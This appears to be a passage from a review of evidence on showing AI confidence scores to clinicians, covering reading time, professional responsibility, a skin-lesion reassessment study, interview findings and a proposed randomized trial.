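A confidence score can add to a clinician's work even if it is easy to read. In Rezaeian and colleagues' study, clinicians did not find the task significantly more demanding or stressful when they first saw probabilities, but they spent longer on low-confidence cases. If a model had low confidence on 30% of a radiologist's scans and each of those took 50% longer, her total reading time would rise by 15%, equivalent to nine extra scans on a list of 60. The extra time is worth it if she catches mistakes, but on a busy day she may not have it. *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information that is too complex or fits badly into their work, and treat the output as right or wrong.

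Clinicians are also responsible for the result. Several of Rollwagen and colleagues' participants said that a person must always check the schedule, and some distrusted the system because its mistakes could harm patients. Responsibility can make professionals read a score more carefully than a crowd worker would, but it may also make them defensive. A doctor who overrules a model at 95% confidence and is wrong may find that harder to justify than a mistake made by following the model, even if she had good reasons. If the model is only 55% confident, she may order another test mainly to protect herself. Participants in the experiments don't face this pressure, because a wrong answer about a past case harms nobody.

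### Evidence from use with patients

In a test closer to practice, Tschandl and colleagues asked 11 physicians to reassess skin growths from patients they had seen in person. The physicians did not know the patients were their own. When they saw the AI's probabilities, they gave the correct diagnosis 75.0% of the time, compared with 55.6% originally (p = .029). In 7 of 45 decisions about benign growths, they switched from removing the growth to monitoring it.

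This could spare patients unnecessary surgery, but the study had no group that reconsidered the cases without AI. The study included only growths that surgeons had removed, and some physicians might have chosen monitoring on a second look even without AI, especially with no worried patient present. The new decisions also didn't affect anyone's treatment.

Some of the evidence on AI tools in everyday use comes from interviews. In *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, doctors described a programme that uses AI to sort chest X-rays. One said that a briefing on the tool's high sensitivity (the share of abnormal X-rays it detects) reassured her that X-rays reported as normal probably were. Sensitivity, like the accuracy figures that the AI Act requires, describes the whole system, not any single result. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer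 Diagnosis*, a radiologist complained that the software "will never say that it doesn't know".

These interviews suggest that doctors want to know how reliable a tool is, but they don't show whether knowing this helps doctors treat patients better. Controlled evidence is scarce even for AI advice in general. A systematic review of AI support in remote consultations, *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, rated the certainty of the evidence as low for improvements in diagnosis and very low for effects on decisions about referrals and tests. Both of the included studies of real virtual care had a high risk of bias, partly because of commercial involvement.

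None of these studies randomly showed or hid a model's confidence while clinicians were treating patients. A hospital that already uses an AI tool could do this by showing doctors the tool's advice for every patient and adding the confidence score for a random half. It would need to record missed diagnoses, unnecessary tests and reading time, because doctors who see the score could miss fewer diagnoses by ordering more tests for everyone.
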